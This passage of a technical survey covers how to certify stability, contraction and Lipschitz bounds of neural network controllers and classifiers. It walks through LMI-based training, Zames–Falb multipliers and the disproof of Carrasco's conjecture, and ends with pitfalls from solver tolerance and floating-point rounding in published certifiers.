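For a network that controls a machine, the storage matrix P is another unknown that multiplies the weights. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) handles these products with a change of variables from robust control. The simplest case is the plant ẋ = ax + bu with u = kx and V = px². Stability requires 2p(a + bk) < 0, which contains the product pk. Substituting n = pk gives 2(ap + bn) < 0, which is linear in p and n. After solving for p and n, we recover k = n/p.

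The full version covers controllers with memory and an implicit layer of activations. The property it enforces is dissipativity, meaning that the stored energy V never rises by more than a specified supply. A supply of zero gives stability, and γ²|d|² − |e|² gives a gain bound of γ. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a reinforcement learning step, which changes the controller's weights from θ to θ′.
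2. With θ′ fixed, look for a P and activation multipliers that certify it. If they exist, keep θ′ and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, translate θ′ into the new variables and find the nearest point that satisfies the LMI.
4. Keep only the P and multipliers from that point. Find the weights nearest to θ′ that they certify, and return to step 1.

Step 4 matters because the nearest point in the new variables may not correspond to the nearest weights. When the network is much larger than the plant, the computation needed grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons for the check in step 2 and with the sixth power for the projections.

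Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a reward that penalises only torque. Networks without constraints learned to output zero and let the pendulum fall. A certified controller with 16 tanh neurons kept it upright with a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee. The proof relies on a sector bound for gravity that holds only up to half a turn from vertical, so it covers only trajectories that stay in that range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average penalty rose from 0.00 with 8 neurons to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32, where training became unstable.

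In a second test, a cart carried a flexible rod. The design model treated the rod as rigid but included an uncertain component large enough to cover the bending. The certificate guaranteed that the gain from disturbances to the state stayed below 1. The certified network earned almost as much reward as the same architecture without constraints, and much more than the certified linear controller.

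They also tried replacing the projection with a penalty on positive eigenvalues of the LMI matrix, which avoids solving an SDP. On the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well as the projection. On the cart, a penalty strong enough to produce certifiable controllers cut the reward to about a quarter, and with weaker penalties the final controllers failed the check.

The same procedure can enforce a stability margin, which aviation regulators require of flight controllers. Classical margins test errors in the actuator's gain and phase separately, so a loop with large classical margins can still fail when both are slightly wrong at once. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, therefore use the disk margin. Its symmetric form models these errors by multiplying the actuator's response by (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), where δ is any complex number with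 magnitude less than α. With α = 2/3, the loop tolerates any gain between half and twice the nominal value, or a phase error of up to 37 degrees, and smaller errors in both together. The uncertainty is added as another block with its own quadratic constraint. The constraint's multiplier stays fixed during a projection and changes only when the check in step 2 succeeds.

Junnarkar's thesis, *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers*, goes on to train controllers with counterexamples and verify them by branch and bound. This approach needs IQCs only for the plant's uncertainties, which makes the test less conservative.

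### Weights that always satisfy the inequality

Direct parameterisation removes the constraint altogether:

1. Find formulas that turn any list of numbers into weights that satisfy the LMI.
2. Compute the weights from the current list, run the network and evaluate the loss.
3. Differentiate through the formulas, update the list by ordinary gradient descent, and return to step 2.

The sandwich layer, which Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced in 2023, is a good example. Its formula is

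h(x) = √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is diagonal with positive entries and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. For two inputs that differ by δx, let δw be the change in the activations' outputs and z = Ψδw. The slope restriction with the weights Ψ² gives δwᵀΨ²(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bδx − δw) ≥ 0, which is the same as

|z|² ≤ √2 zᵀBδx.

The layer's output changes by δh = √2 Aᵀz. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

|δh|² = 2|z|² − 2|Bᵀz|² ≤ 2√2 zᵀBδx − 2|Bᵀz|² = |δx|² − |δx − √2 Bᵀz|².

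The last term can only lower the right-hand side, so |δh| ≤ |δx| and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. A and B can be the two blocks of (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M, where M is any matrix with linearly independent rows. The entries of Ψ can be exponentials of unconstrained real parameters. A stack of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz, and multiplying its output by L gives a network with Lipschitz bound L.

The earlier network ReLU(d + b₁) − ReLU(d + b₂) is a sandwich layer with Ψ = I, B = (1, 1)/√2 and A = (1, −1)/√2. The product of its weight matrices' norms is 2, so a method that keeps each norm at or below 1 would have to scale the function by 1/2. The sandwich layer can represent the function without scaling it because its free parameters include the multipliers Ψ².

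SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) compute h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹φ(Wᵀx + b), with a diagonal T large enough that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. Orthogonal layers, another common choice, preserve the length of every vector. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compared such designs by their average rank across many datasets, where 1 is best. For accuracy, sandwich layers came first with 2.02, followed by the better of the paper's two proposed designs with 2.72, orthogonal layers with 3.42 and SLL with 3.43. The gap between first and second place barely exceeds the 0.685 the statistical test requires.

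### Recurrent networks that contract

The property to build into a recurrent network is usually contraction. A system is contracting if any two trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially, so the effect of the starting state dies out whatever the input is. This is stronger than having one stable equilibrium, and it fits learned models well because it doesn't require knowing the equilibrium in advance.

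A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is a Lur'e system in which training chooses all the matrices. Its activations form an implicit layer, w = φ(Cx + Dw + …), and we can write its state update as Ex⁺ = Fx + Gw + …, where the dots stand for inputs and biases. The network contracts if some P and diagonal Λ make the matrix with the rows

(E + Eᵀ − P, −CᵀΛ, Fᵀ)
(−ΛC, 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ, Gᵀ)
(F, G, P)

positive definite. If we treat ΛC and ΛD as unknowns, every entry is linear. For any square matrix X and any ε > 0, XᵀX + εI is positive definite, so we can compute it from a free X and read off its blocks. The last row gives F, G and P, the middle row gives ΛC, and the other two diagonal blocks leave some freedom in E, Λ and D. The middle block also ensures that the implicit layer is well-posed. The storage function is (Eδx)ᵀP⁻¹(Eδx), where δx is the difference between two states.

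RENs are slow because they generally have to solve the implicit layer iteratively at every time step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces that layer with an ordinary deep network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction, such as a stack of sandwich layers, and parameterises the linear part so that the whole loop is contracting and Lipschitz. In system identification, observer design, feedback control and image classification, training and inference were up to ten times faster than with RENs, and performance was similar.

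### Sharp conditions for contraction

In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) ask how large the set of contracting weights can be. They study firing-rate networks, ẋ = −x + φ(Wx + Bu), and Hopfield networks, ẋ = −x + Wφ(x) + Bu, along with discrete-time versions of both. Many earlier conditions assume only that the activation's slopes lie in [−1, 1]. Under that assumption, a single firing-rate neuron with weight w is guaranteed to be contracting only if |w| < 1. If the slopes lie in [0, 1], the neuron is contracting for any w below 1, including −10, because strong negative feedback only speeds up convergence. In discrete time, contraction would not be guaranteed for w = −10, since the state could overshoot by more at every step.

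These differences carry over to larger networks. Every W that satisfies the LMIs for slopes in [−1, 1] also satisfies those for [0, 1], and every W that satisfies the discrete-time LMIs also satisfies the continuous-time ones. W passes the firing-rate test exactly when Wᵀ passes the Hopfield test. For symmetric W whose largest eigenvalue a lies between 0 and 1, the new LMI proves contraction at the rate 1 − a, which matches the best known result.

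They also solve the continuous-time firing-rate LMI for W. For a contraction rate of at least c, every solution has the form

W = 2√(1−c) Q^(−1/2)SP^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P,

where P is positive definite, Q is diagonal with positive entries, and S stretches no vector. For one neuron, writing y = √(P/Q) turns this into w = 2√(1−c) Sy − y² with |S| ≤ 1, which covers exactly the values w ≤ 1 − c. Training can therefore reach every W that the LMI certifies.

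As an application, they built implicit image classifiers in which smaller networks compute W from the input image. On CIFAR-10, one reached 78.27% accuracy with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0% for an earlier implicit design with 172,000. With augmented training data it reached 82.30%, while the earlier design needed 854,000 parameters to reach 82.0%. For each image, the dynamics are guaranteed to have exactly one equilibrium and to converge to it. This does not give a global Lipschitz bound from image to output, because W changes with the image.

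### The Youla-REN controller

A contracting network can still destabilise a plant when connected to it in a feedback loop. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, avoid this by restricting the network's input. They start with a controller that already stabilises the plant and an observer that predicts the next measurement. A REN receives only the prediction error and adds its output ũ to the existing controller's command.

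Take the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u + d, where d is a disturbance and we measure x. The observer updates its estimate by x̂⁺ = 1.5x̂ + u + (x − x̂), and the command is u = −x̂ + ũ. The prediction error e = x − x̂ then obeys

e⁺ = 0.5e + d, while x⁺ = 0.5x + e + ũ + d.

The command u no longer appears in the first equation, so the REN can't influence its own input. ũ acts on the rest of the loop as another bounded disturbance, so every stable REN gives a stable loop. A network that acted on x directly would not have this guarantee. For example, ũ = x would make the state grow by a factor of 1.5 at every step.

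For a nonlinear plant with incomplete measurements, the prediction error can depend on ũ. Barbara and colleagues show that disturbances can then destroy contraction of the closed loop. They prove a weaker property, that the loop contracts with respect to known inputs and its response to unknown inputs stays bounded. The stronger guarantee holds if the plant is linear or the full state is measurable. Unlike the projection method, this approach needs a stabilising controller to begin with, but training involves no SDPs.

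Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, prove that one can design the controller and observer separately. If the plant contracts when the controller receives the full state, and the observer also contracts, then under Lipschitz conditions on the controller and plant the combined loop converges exponentially from every starting state. The combined loop need not be contracting.

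### Does a tight bound cost accuracy?

A Lipschitz bound alone does not make a classifier less accurate, since dividing all its scores by 100 divides its Lipschitz constant by 100 without changing any labels. This also divides the margins by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. The lower accuracy often held against Lipschitz-bounded networks may come from requiring margins that are large relative to the bound.

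Designers can choose how to balance robustness against accuracy during training. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets this balance with a temperature, a factor that scales the scores inside the training loss. Raising the temperature favours accuracy over robustness.

On standard benchmarks, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The table shows results for earlier networks, taken from *LipNeXt* (2026), with ε measured as the length of the change to the whole image.

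| Dataset and network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 | ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LiResNet | 83M | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

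Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the loss in accuracy is large. These radii are also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if all of them change equally, ε = 36/255 allows each to change by only about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The two CIFAR-10 rows show the trade-off, since AOL is less accurate than SLL but has higher certified accuracy at the two larger radii. But a different design can improve both. On Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet beats LiResNet on every measure with fewer parameters. LipNeXt, which scales to more than a billion parameters, beats the earlier networks on every measure except certified accuracy at the largest radius on CIFAR-10, where it does not beat AOL's 49.0%.

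The loss of accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST, Pauli and colleagues reduced the bound elevenfold and lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. In a small two-dimensional problem where the ordinary network overfitted, their constrained network was more accurate (90.56% against 88.66%). The objection is strongest for harder image datasets, where no certified network yet comes close to the accuracy of ordinary ones.

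## What a failed test means

If the solver finds no solution to the matrix inequality, the loop may still be stable and the Lipschitz bound may still be true. Infeasibility rules out only certificates of the form we searched for. The table gives five possible causes, with small examples from earlier sections.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The property is false | x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 tanh x diverges from x = 3 | Search for a counterexample |
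| The constraints allow too many functions | The loop of two ReLUs with weights ±0.7 fails with slope constraints and passes with ReLU constraints | Add facts about the activation |
| The filter is too short | One ReLU with 1.4(2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z) fails with no stored values and passes with one | Store more values |
| The local region is badly chosen | x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 tanh x fails on \|x\| ≤ 2.5 and passes on \|x\| ≤ 2 | Vary the region |
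| The solver fails | x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x) with r = 0.25 has a solution only at λ = 0.4, which rounding errors can hide | Ask for slightly less, such as r = 0.26 |

### Reading the solver's answer

A solver that reports a problem as infeasible usually returns a solution of the dual problem as proof. If the solver stops because of numerical trouble or an iteration limit, a certificate for the network may still exist.

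The dual solution can also show which constraint is too weak. Suppose we want to prove that x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 tanh x converges whenever |x| ≤ 1 at the start, but we use the global sector [0, 1]. With V = px², the test looks for p > 0 and λ ≥ 0 such that

p(1.2x − 0.5w)² − px² + 2λw(x − w) < 0

for every non-zero (x, w). At x = 1 and w = 0 the left side is 0.44p, whatever λ is, so no choice works. This single point is a dual solution. But tanh outputs 0.76 at x = 1, not 0, so the point reveals a gap in the constraint. The earlier local bound excludes it, and the test passes.

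If tanh had passed through that point, we would have learned only that x² is the wrong Lyapunov function. A point that the network can reach does, however, disprove a Lipschitz or output bound. In larger problems the dual solution is a matrix that may combine several points, which makes it harder to interpret.

### Proving that no multiplier exists

A longer filter can't help if no Zames–Falb multiplier of any length exists, and for some loops we can prove this. Consider a sinusoid that repeats every three steps, so that ω = 2π/3. We can write any multiplier as

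M(z) = (1 − Σ h_j) + Σ h_j(1 − z⁻ʲ).

If φ needn't be odd, all the weights are non-negative. At this frequency z⁻ʲ takes only three values, so 1 − z⁻ʲ is either 0 or 1.5 ± 0.87i, which has a phase of ±30°. M is a sum of these numbers with non-negative weights, so its phase is also between −30° and 30°. If the phase of 1 + kG is 120° or more at this frequency, multiplying by M can't bring it within 90° of zero, as the stability condition requires.

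This is an example of a phase limitation. In *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers*, Zhang, Carrasco and Heath (2020) derive the general rule that at a frequency whose sinusoid repeats every T steps, the multiplier's phase is at most 90° − 180°/T. If φ is an odd function and T is an odd number, the limit is 90° − 90°/T. They also show that a multiplier with a single shift attains the limit. At frequencies whose sinusoids never repeat, the phase can come as close to 90° as we like.

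In continuous time a delay can have any length, so a single frequency gives no such limit. *Phase limitations of multipliers at harmonics* (Heath, Carrasco and Zhang, 2021) derives limits from two frequencies whose ratio is rational. For example, if the phase of 1 + kG is 170° at one frequency and below −20° at twice that frequency, no multiplier exists for general slope-restricted φ. The limits are stricter when φ isn't monotone. If φ merely lies between a monotone function and twice that function, *Phase limitations of multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds* (Heath and Carrasco, 2024) gives a limit of 30° at every frequency.

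To get a duality bound, we give each of several frequencies a non-negative weight and add up the weighted real parts that the stability condition requires to be positive. If the total is zero or negative for every multiplier, no multiplier satisfies the condition. We only need to check the multipliers 1 − z⁻ʲ, because M is built from them. On a grid of equally spaced frequencies, only finitely many of these need checking, so a linear program can find the weights.

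As an example, take the plant G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9) in the loop

v(t+2) = −1.8v(t+1) − 0.9v(t) + 1.1φ(v(t+1)) + 0.6φ(v(t)).

Here φ enters with a positive sign, so the stability condition is Re{M(1/k − G)} > 0. With k = 1.85 and weights of 5.76 at ω = 2π/5 and 1 at ω = 4π/5, the weighted totals for shifts of one to four steps are −4.95, −0.030, −1.65 and −0.015. A shift of five steps gives zero, and the values then repeat. So no Zames–Falb multiplier can prove stability for k = 1.85, or for any larger k, since raising k never increases the totals. These multipliers can prove stability only up to about k = 1.8408.

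### Carrasco's conjecture

If no multiplier exists, the loop might be unstable for some φ, and it is unstable for some φ when a single frequency is enough to rule out multipliers. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* shows that if the phase of 1 + kG is within 180°/T of 180°, some φ with slopes in [0, k] makes the loop repeat every T steps. For z/(z² − 1.8z + 0.81), multipliers prove stability for slopes up to 1.3028317, and at 1.3028373 some φ makes the loop repeat every seven steps. If φ must be odd, the two numbers are 1.3511322 and 1.3575410.

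Small gaps like these made it plausible that the Zames–Falb test is exact, as the 2016 tutorial on these multipliers had conjectured. Zhang and colleagues trace this idea, now called Carrasco's conjecture, to the later paper *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (2017).

*On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Su, Seiler and colleagues, 2021) identifies the S-procedure as the missing step in proving the converse, that a multiplier exists whenever the loop is stable for every monotone nonlinearity. Two other steps hold. The rearrangement inequalities, one for each way of reordering a signal, describe monotone functions exactly, apart from limiting cases. If a time-varying multiplier proves the loop stable, so does a time-invariant one. For signals over infinite time, the S-procedure is exact with any finite number of suitable constraints,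 but there are infinitely many reorderings. The paper therefore proves the converse only for a larger class of nonlinearities, which has to satisfy only finitely many of the inequalities.

Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, proved that the test is exact for a different loop, in which d copies of G sit side by side and a slope-restricted function with d inputs and d outputs replaces φ. This function can couple the copies and, after the usual loop transformation, is the gradient of a convex function. The multiplier test gives the same answer for every d. If it fails, then for some d there are such functions that make the loop's gain as large as we like. For the plant above, five copies are enough once k exceeds 1.8408, and the loop can then have a trajectory that repeats every five steps.

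With a single copy, the inputs and outputs of φ must be in the same order along a line, and this extra restriction might keep the loop stable even when the test fails. Kharitenko and Scherer conjectured that this sometimes happens, which would make Carrasco's conjecture false.

### A stable loop with no multiplier

Kharitenko disproved Carrasco's conjecture using this same plant in *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails* (July 2026). Zames–Falb constraints multiply values of w = φ(v) by values of u = v − w/k, but never contain products of two values of u or of two values of w. Kharitenko asked whether allowing those products gives anything new.

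ChatGPT 5.5 supplied an example with two time steps:

u₀² + u₁² + w₀² + w₁² + 1.5u₀w₀ + 2u₁w₀ − 4u₀w₁ + 1.5u₁w₁ ≥ 0.

This holds whenever u and w come from a slope-restricted φ with φ(0) = 0. Suppose that u₀ ≥ u₁ ≥ 0. Then w₀ ≥ w₁ ≥ 0, and the mixed terms add up to at least −2.5(u₀ − u₁)w₁. The four squares add up to at least 2√2(u₀ − u₁)w₁, which is at least 2.5(u₀ − u₁)w₁. The other orderings work similarly.

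No Zames–Falb constraint implies this inequality. If one did, subtracting it would leave a form that is non-negative for all u and w. The constraint's matrix has rows (a, −p) and (−q, b), where p and q are non-negative and at most b. The matrix of the remaining mixed terms then has rows (0.75 − a, 1 + p) and (q − 2, 0.75 − b), and it must not stretch any vector. Its second column has length at most 1 only if p = 0 and b = 0.75. But then q is at most 0.75, so the entry q − 2 is at least 1.25 in size and the matrix stretches some vector.

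To find every valid constraint over N steps, Kharitenko sorts the N values of u together with zero, which gives (N+1)! possible orders. Within each order, we can write the values of u in terms of the gaps between neighbours, which are non-negative. Since w has the same order, its gaps are non-negative too. A constraint is valid exactly when, for every order, its matrix is copositive when written in terms of these 2N gaps.

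The table gives the largest slope for which each type of constraint proved the loop stable.

| Steps N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames–Falb | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| Copositive | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |

With four steps, the new test already exceeds the limit of 1.8408 that applies to Zames–Falb multipliers of any length. To rule out rounding errors, Kharitenko also gives a certificate for slope 2 in rational numbers, which satisfies the inequalities exactly.

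The result at N = 5 is almost the best possible, because the phase condition gives instability from 73/34, or about 2.1471. The function

φ(x) = (73/34)·max(0, x − 0.267)

makes the loop repeat 0.733, 0.267, −0.541 forever. It is a single ReLU with a weight and a bias. For this plant, then, Zames–Falb multipliers fall about 14% short of the true limit.

The new test takes a lot of computation, with 720 copositivity conditions for five steps and 5,040 for six. Kharitenko replaces copositivity with the S + N condition from the ReLU tests, which is exact here only for N = 2. The same constraints also apply to identical neurons at one instant, but a layer of ten tanh neurons would need 11! conditions, or about 40 million.

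### Lower bounds for networks

The distance between any two outputs of a network, divided by the distance between the corresponding inputs, is a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Adversarial attacks are a good way to find pairs that give a large lower bound, because they use gradients to look for small input changes with a large effect. For an ℓ2 gain, we can get a lower bound by simulating the system from rest with any input and comparing the output's energy with the input's. If a trajectory starts inside a proposed region of attraction and never settles, the region is too large.

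Simulations that converge are much weaker evidence. For x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 tanh x, every simulation that starts between −2.4 and 2.4 converges, but trajectories that start beyond about ±2.46 diverge.

If the upper and lower bounds agree, both are exact, as in the earlier three-ReLU network, where both were 1.1817. If they don't, either the test is conservative or the attack missed the worst input. The solution of the SDP sometimes shows which. Ebihara and colleagues derive a way to check this for their local bound around a fixed input d₀, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

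The dual of the SDP has an unknown matrix H that replaces zzᵀ, where z = (1, d, w), d is an input and w contains the activations' outputs. If the optimal H has rank one, it equals zzᵀ for a single z. The constraints on H then become the three conditions that define ReLU, so w contains the network's true activations at d. The bound is therefore exact, and d is a worst-case input.

They first tried this on a random network with three inputs and six ReLUs, allowing input changes of length up to 0.1. The SDP bounded the output change by 0.1088. H had rank one, and the input they read from it changed the output by the same amount, to four decimal places.

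The second network classified MNIST digits with 500 ReLUs, too many for the SDP to be solved with all of them. But for changes of length up to 0.1 around the chosen image of a 2, only 26 of the ReLUs could switch between on and off. Removing the others from the test made the SDP solvable in 2,289 seconds. It showed that the output could move by at most 0.1416, and this bound was exact because H again had rank one. Changing the label would require the output to move by at least 0.1485, so the network classifies every image in this range as a 2.

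If H has rank greater than one, the check is inconclusive. The check also requires the full set of ReLU constraints. With slope constraints alone, a rank-one solution can describe activations that the network never produces, as when LipSDP gives a bound of 1 for ReLU(d) − ReLU(d).

### What to try after a failure

This order puts the cheap checks first.

1. Read the solver's status. If it stopped without proving infeasibility, rescale the variables, ask for a slightly weaker bound or try another solver.
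2. Look for a counterexample by simulation or an adversarial attack. If there is one, change the property or the network.
3. For a feedback loop, replace all the activations by one fixed gain and compute the eigenvalues for several gains between 0 and 1. If any of these linear loops is unstable, global slope constraints can't prove stability. Use local bounds or constraints specific to the activation.
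4. Look at the dual solution. If it contains values that the activations can't produce, add a constraint that excludes them.
5. Make the local region smaller, then larger.
6. Store more past values until the bound stops improving.
7. If the loop has a single nonlinearity, compute a duality bound. If no Zames–Falb multiplier exists, switch to ReLU constraints or to the copositive test over a few steps.
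8. Settle for a larger gain or a smaller region, or retrain the network with the certificate as part of the training objective.

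## Checking a certificate and choosing between verification methods

When the solver returns a solution, someone else can check it without repeating the search. They need the network's weights, the plant model, the property and the certificate's numbers (P, the multipliers and the bound). These numbers give values to all the unknowns, so checking takes far less computation than searching.

1. Confirm that the constraints suit the activation and the property. For example, a Lipschitz certificate of the LipSDP form with off-diagonal entries in Λ repeats the error in the first LipSDP paper, and ReLU constraints prove nothing about tanh.
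2. Test well-posedness if the network has an implicit layer.
3. Rebuild the matrix from the weights of the network that will actually run. A matrix saved by the solver may come from an older version of the network or contain a coding error.
4. Check that every multiplier has the required sign, that P is positive definite, and that the rebuilt matrix satisfies its inequality with a margin larger than the rounding error.
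5. If the constraints hold only locally, check that the certified region lies inside the region where they hold. If they have memory, check that they are hard.
6. Find out which number format the network will run in, and allow for its rounding.

### When solver tolerance hides a false certificate

Numerical solvers accept small violations of the constraints, often around 10⁻⁸, so they can certify an unstable system as stable. For example, proving that x⁺ = 2x is stable with V = px² requires p > 0 and 4p − p < 0, which is impossible. But with p = 10⁻⁹ the left side of the second inequality is 3·10⁻⁹, which is within the tolerance, so a solver may report success. Requiring p ≥ 1 prevents this, because the violation is then at least 3.

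A small violation in a Lipschitz certificate is sometimes repairable. Suppose the LipSDP matrix for one hidden layer has a lowest eigenvalue of −ε instead of zero. The activations' outputs change by at most ‖W₁‖|δd|, so the network still satisfies

|δf|² ≤ (L² + ε(1 + ‖W₁‖²))|δd|².

With L = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and ‖W₁‖ = 10, the corrected bound is 1.00005. With five hidden layers whose weight matrices all have norm 10, the same correction gives a bound of about 100, so a deep network needs a much more accurate solution.

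The eigenvalue calculation also has rounding error, which in double precision is roughly 10⁻¹⁶ times the number of rows times the size of the largest eigenvalue. The margin should be well above this error, which is about 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 rows and a largest eigenvalue of 10⁴. The best possible bound often leaves no margin, as with r = 0.25 in the scalar loop x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x), so a slightly weaker bound is easier to check.

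Exact arithmetic removes the remaining doubt. Every floating-point weight is already a fraction, so once we round P and the multipliers to nearby fractions, we can carry out Gaussian elimination exactly. A symmetric matrix is positive definite if and only if all its pivots are positive. For the first certificate of this scalar loop, the matrix with its sign reversed has rows (3/4, −1/10) and (−1/10, 9/25), and its pivots are 3/4 and 26/75. Kharitenko's rational certificate for the stable loop with no Zames–Falb multiplier can also be checked exactly. But the fractions grow long during elimination, so this approach is slow for large matrices.

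### Errors in published certifiers

Even if a theorem is correct, a bug in the program that applies it can make a certificate wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in an earlier certifier, by Leino and colleagues, that compares the margin between scores with a Lipschitz bound.

The first fault affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. For 98.42% of the 10,000 test images, the network's classification was correct and the certifier certified it as robust to changes of length 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that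 distance for 8,682 of the certified images. The second fault was that the certifier certified, at every radius, any input whose scores were all equal. The third was that rounding could produce a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with tiny weights.

Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a matrix's norm, also gives an invalid upper bound if stopped early. It measures how much the matrix stretches a vector, improves the vector and repeats, so its estimates approach the norm from below. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, starting from (1, 1) gives a first estimate of 1.58. Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose. Its estimates approach the norm from above, so each one is a valid bound. For the same matrix, the first three are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

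Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. The proof covers the program itself, so it rules out all three faults. But the certifier is slow, taking tens of hours to compute the norms for a CIFAR-10 network.

### Rounding in the network itself

Even an exact certificate describes a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. For example, the function f(d) = (d + 10⁶) − 10⁶ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in real arithmetic. In float32, the common 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so f(0.031) rounds to 0 and f(0.032) rounds to 0.0625. The output changes 62.5 times as much as the input. Inputs closer to either side of this jump give even larger ratios, so no useful Lipschitz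 bound holds for the rounded function.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses this effect to obtain false certificates from the verified certifier. Murray added 10⁶ to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the output biases to cancel it. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images for changes of length up to 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the float32 network classified differently. With larger biases of 3·10⁶ and 4·10⁶, the same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

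In networks without such tampering, the search found no false certificates at the usual radii, and found some only for changes of length between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. Ordinary float32 networks may be safe in practice, but one can't tell them from the modified ones using a real-arithmetic certificate.

Murray's remedy keeps the real-arithmetic Lipschitz constant but requires the margin to exceed the usual amount plus a bound on the rounding error at the given input and everywhere within the radius. On MNIST, the share of images that are correctly classified and certified falls from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when measurements from a 64-bit run tighten the bound. For networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic, the extra requirement does not lower this share on these test sets. A 64-bit Gram iteration that tracks its own rounding error cuts the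 time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms to 19.5 seconds.

Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is not formally verified. Both this certifier and the Dafny one use products of norms, so neither can check a matrix inequality from LipSDP or an IQC test.

The order of operations also affects the result. In float32, (0.03 + 10⁶) − 10⁶ is 0, but 0.03 + (10⁶ − 10⁶) is 0.03. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore argues that verifiers prove properties of the wrong model when they analyse the full-precision model instead of the deployed one. Software verifiers can in principle analyse the deployed code directly, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they scale poorly to large networks and that earlier studies found many incorrect results in some settings.

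Rounding adds a small disturbance at every step of a feedback loop. If the error in each step of x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x) is at most η, the certificate gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + η. The state then converges to the interval from −2η to 2η, but not necessarily to zero. This is usually good enough for a machine, as long as the certified region leaves room for the errors.

### Methods that split the problem into cases

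IQC tests replace each activation with inequalities. Three other methods can recover the activation's exact behaviour by dividing the problem into cases.

Bound propagation encloses each activation between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the network. If the bounds are too loose, branch and bound splits the input region, or splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases, and tries again on each part. For f(d) = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d) on [−1, 1], splitting at zero makes both ReLUs linear on each half, which proves that the output is zero, whereas LipSDP can prove only a Lipschitz bound of 1. However, the number of cases in branch and bound can grow exponentially, and the result applies only to the chosen region.

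Mixed-integer linear programming gives each ReLU a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output w satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ ua, w ≤ v − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces w = v, and a = 0 forces w = 0. The solver can therefore find the exact maximum output over a region, but n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Smooth networks have no general exact formulation of this kind, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) note in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*.

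Enumeration lists every region on which a ReLU network is affine. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check a Lyapunov function V that is itself a ReLU network. Because V is affine in each region, its minimum there is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant in each region, so only the plant's dynamics make the decrease condition nonlinear. Branch and bound then checks that condition without approximating the dynamics by linear pieces.

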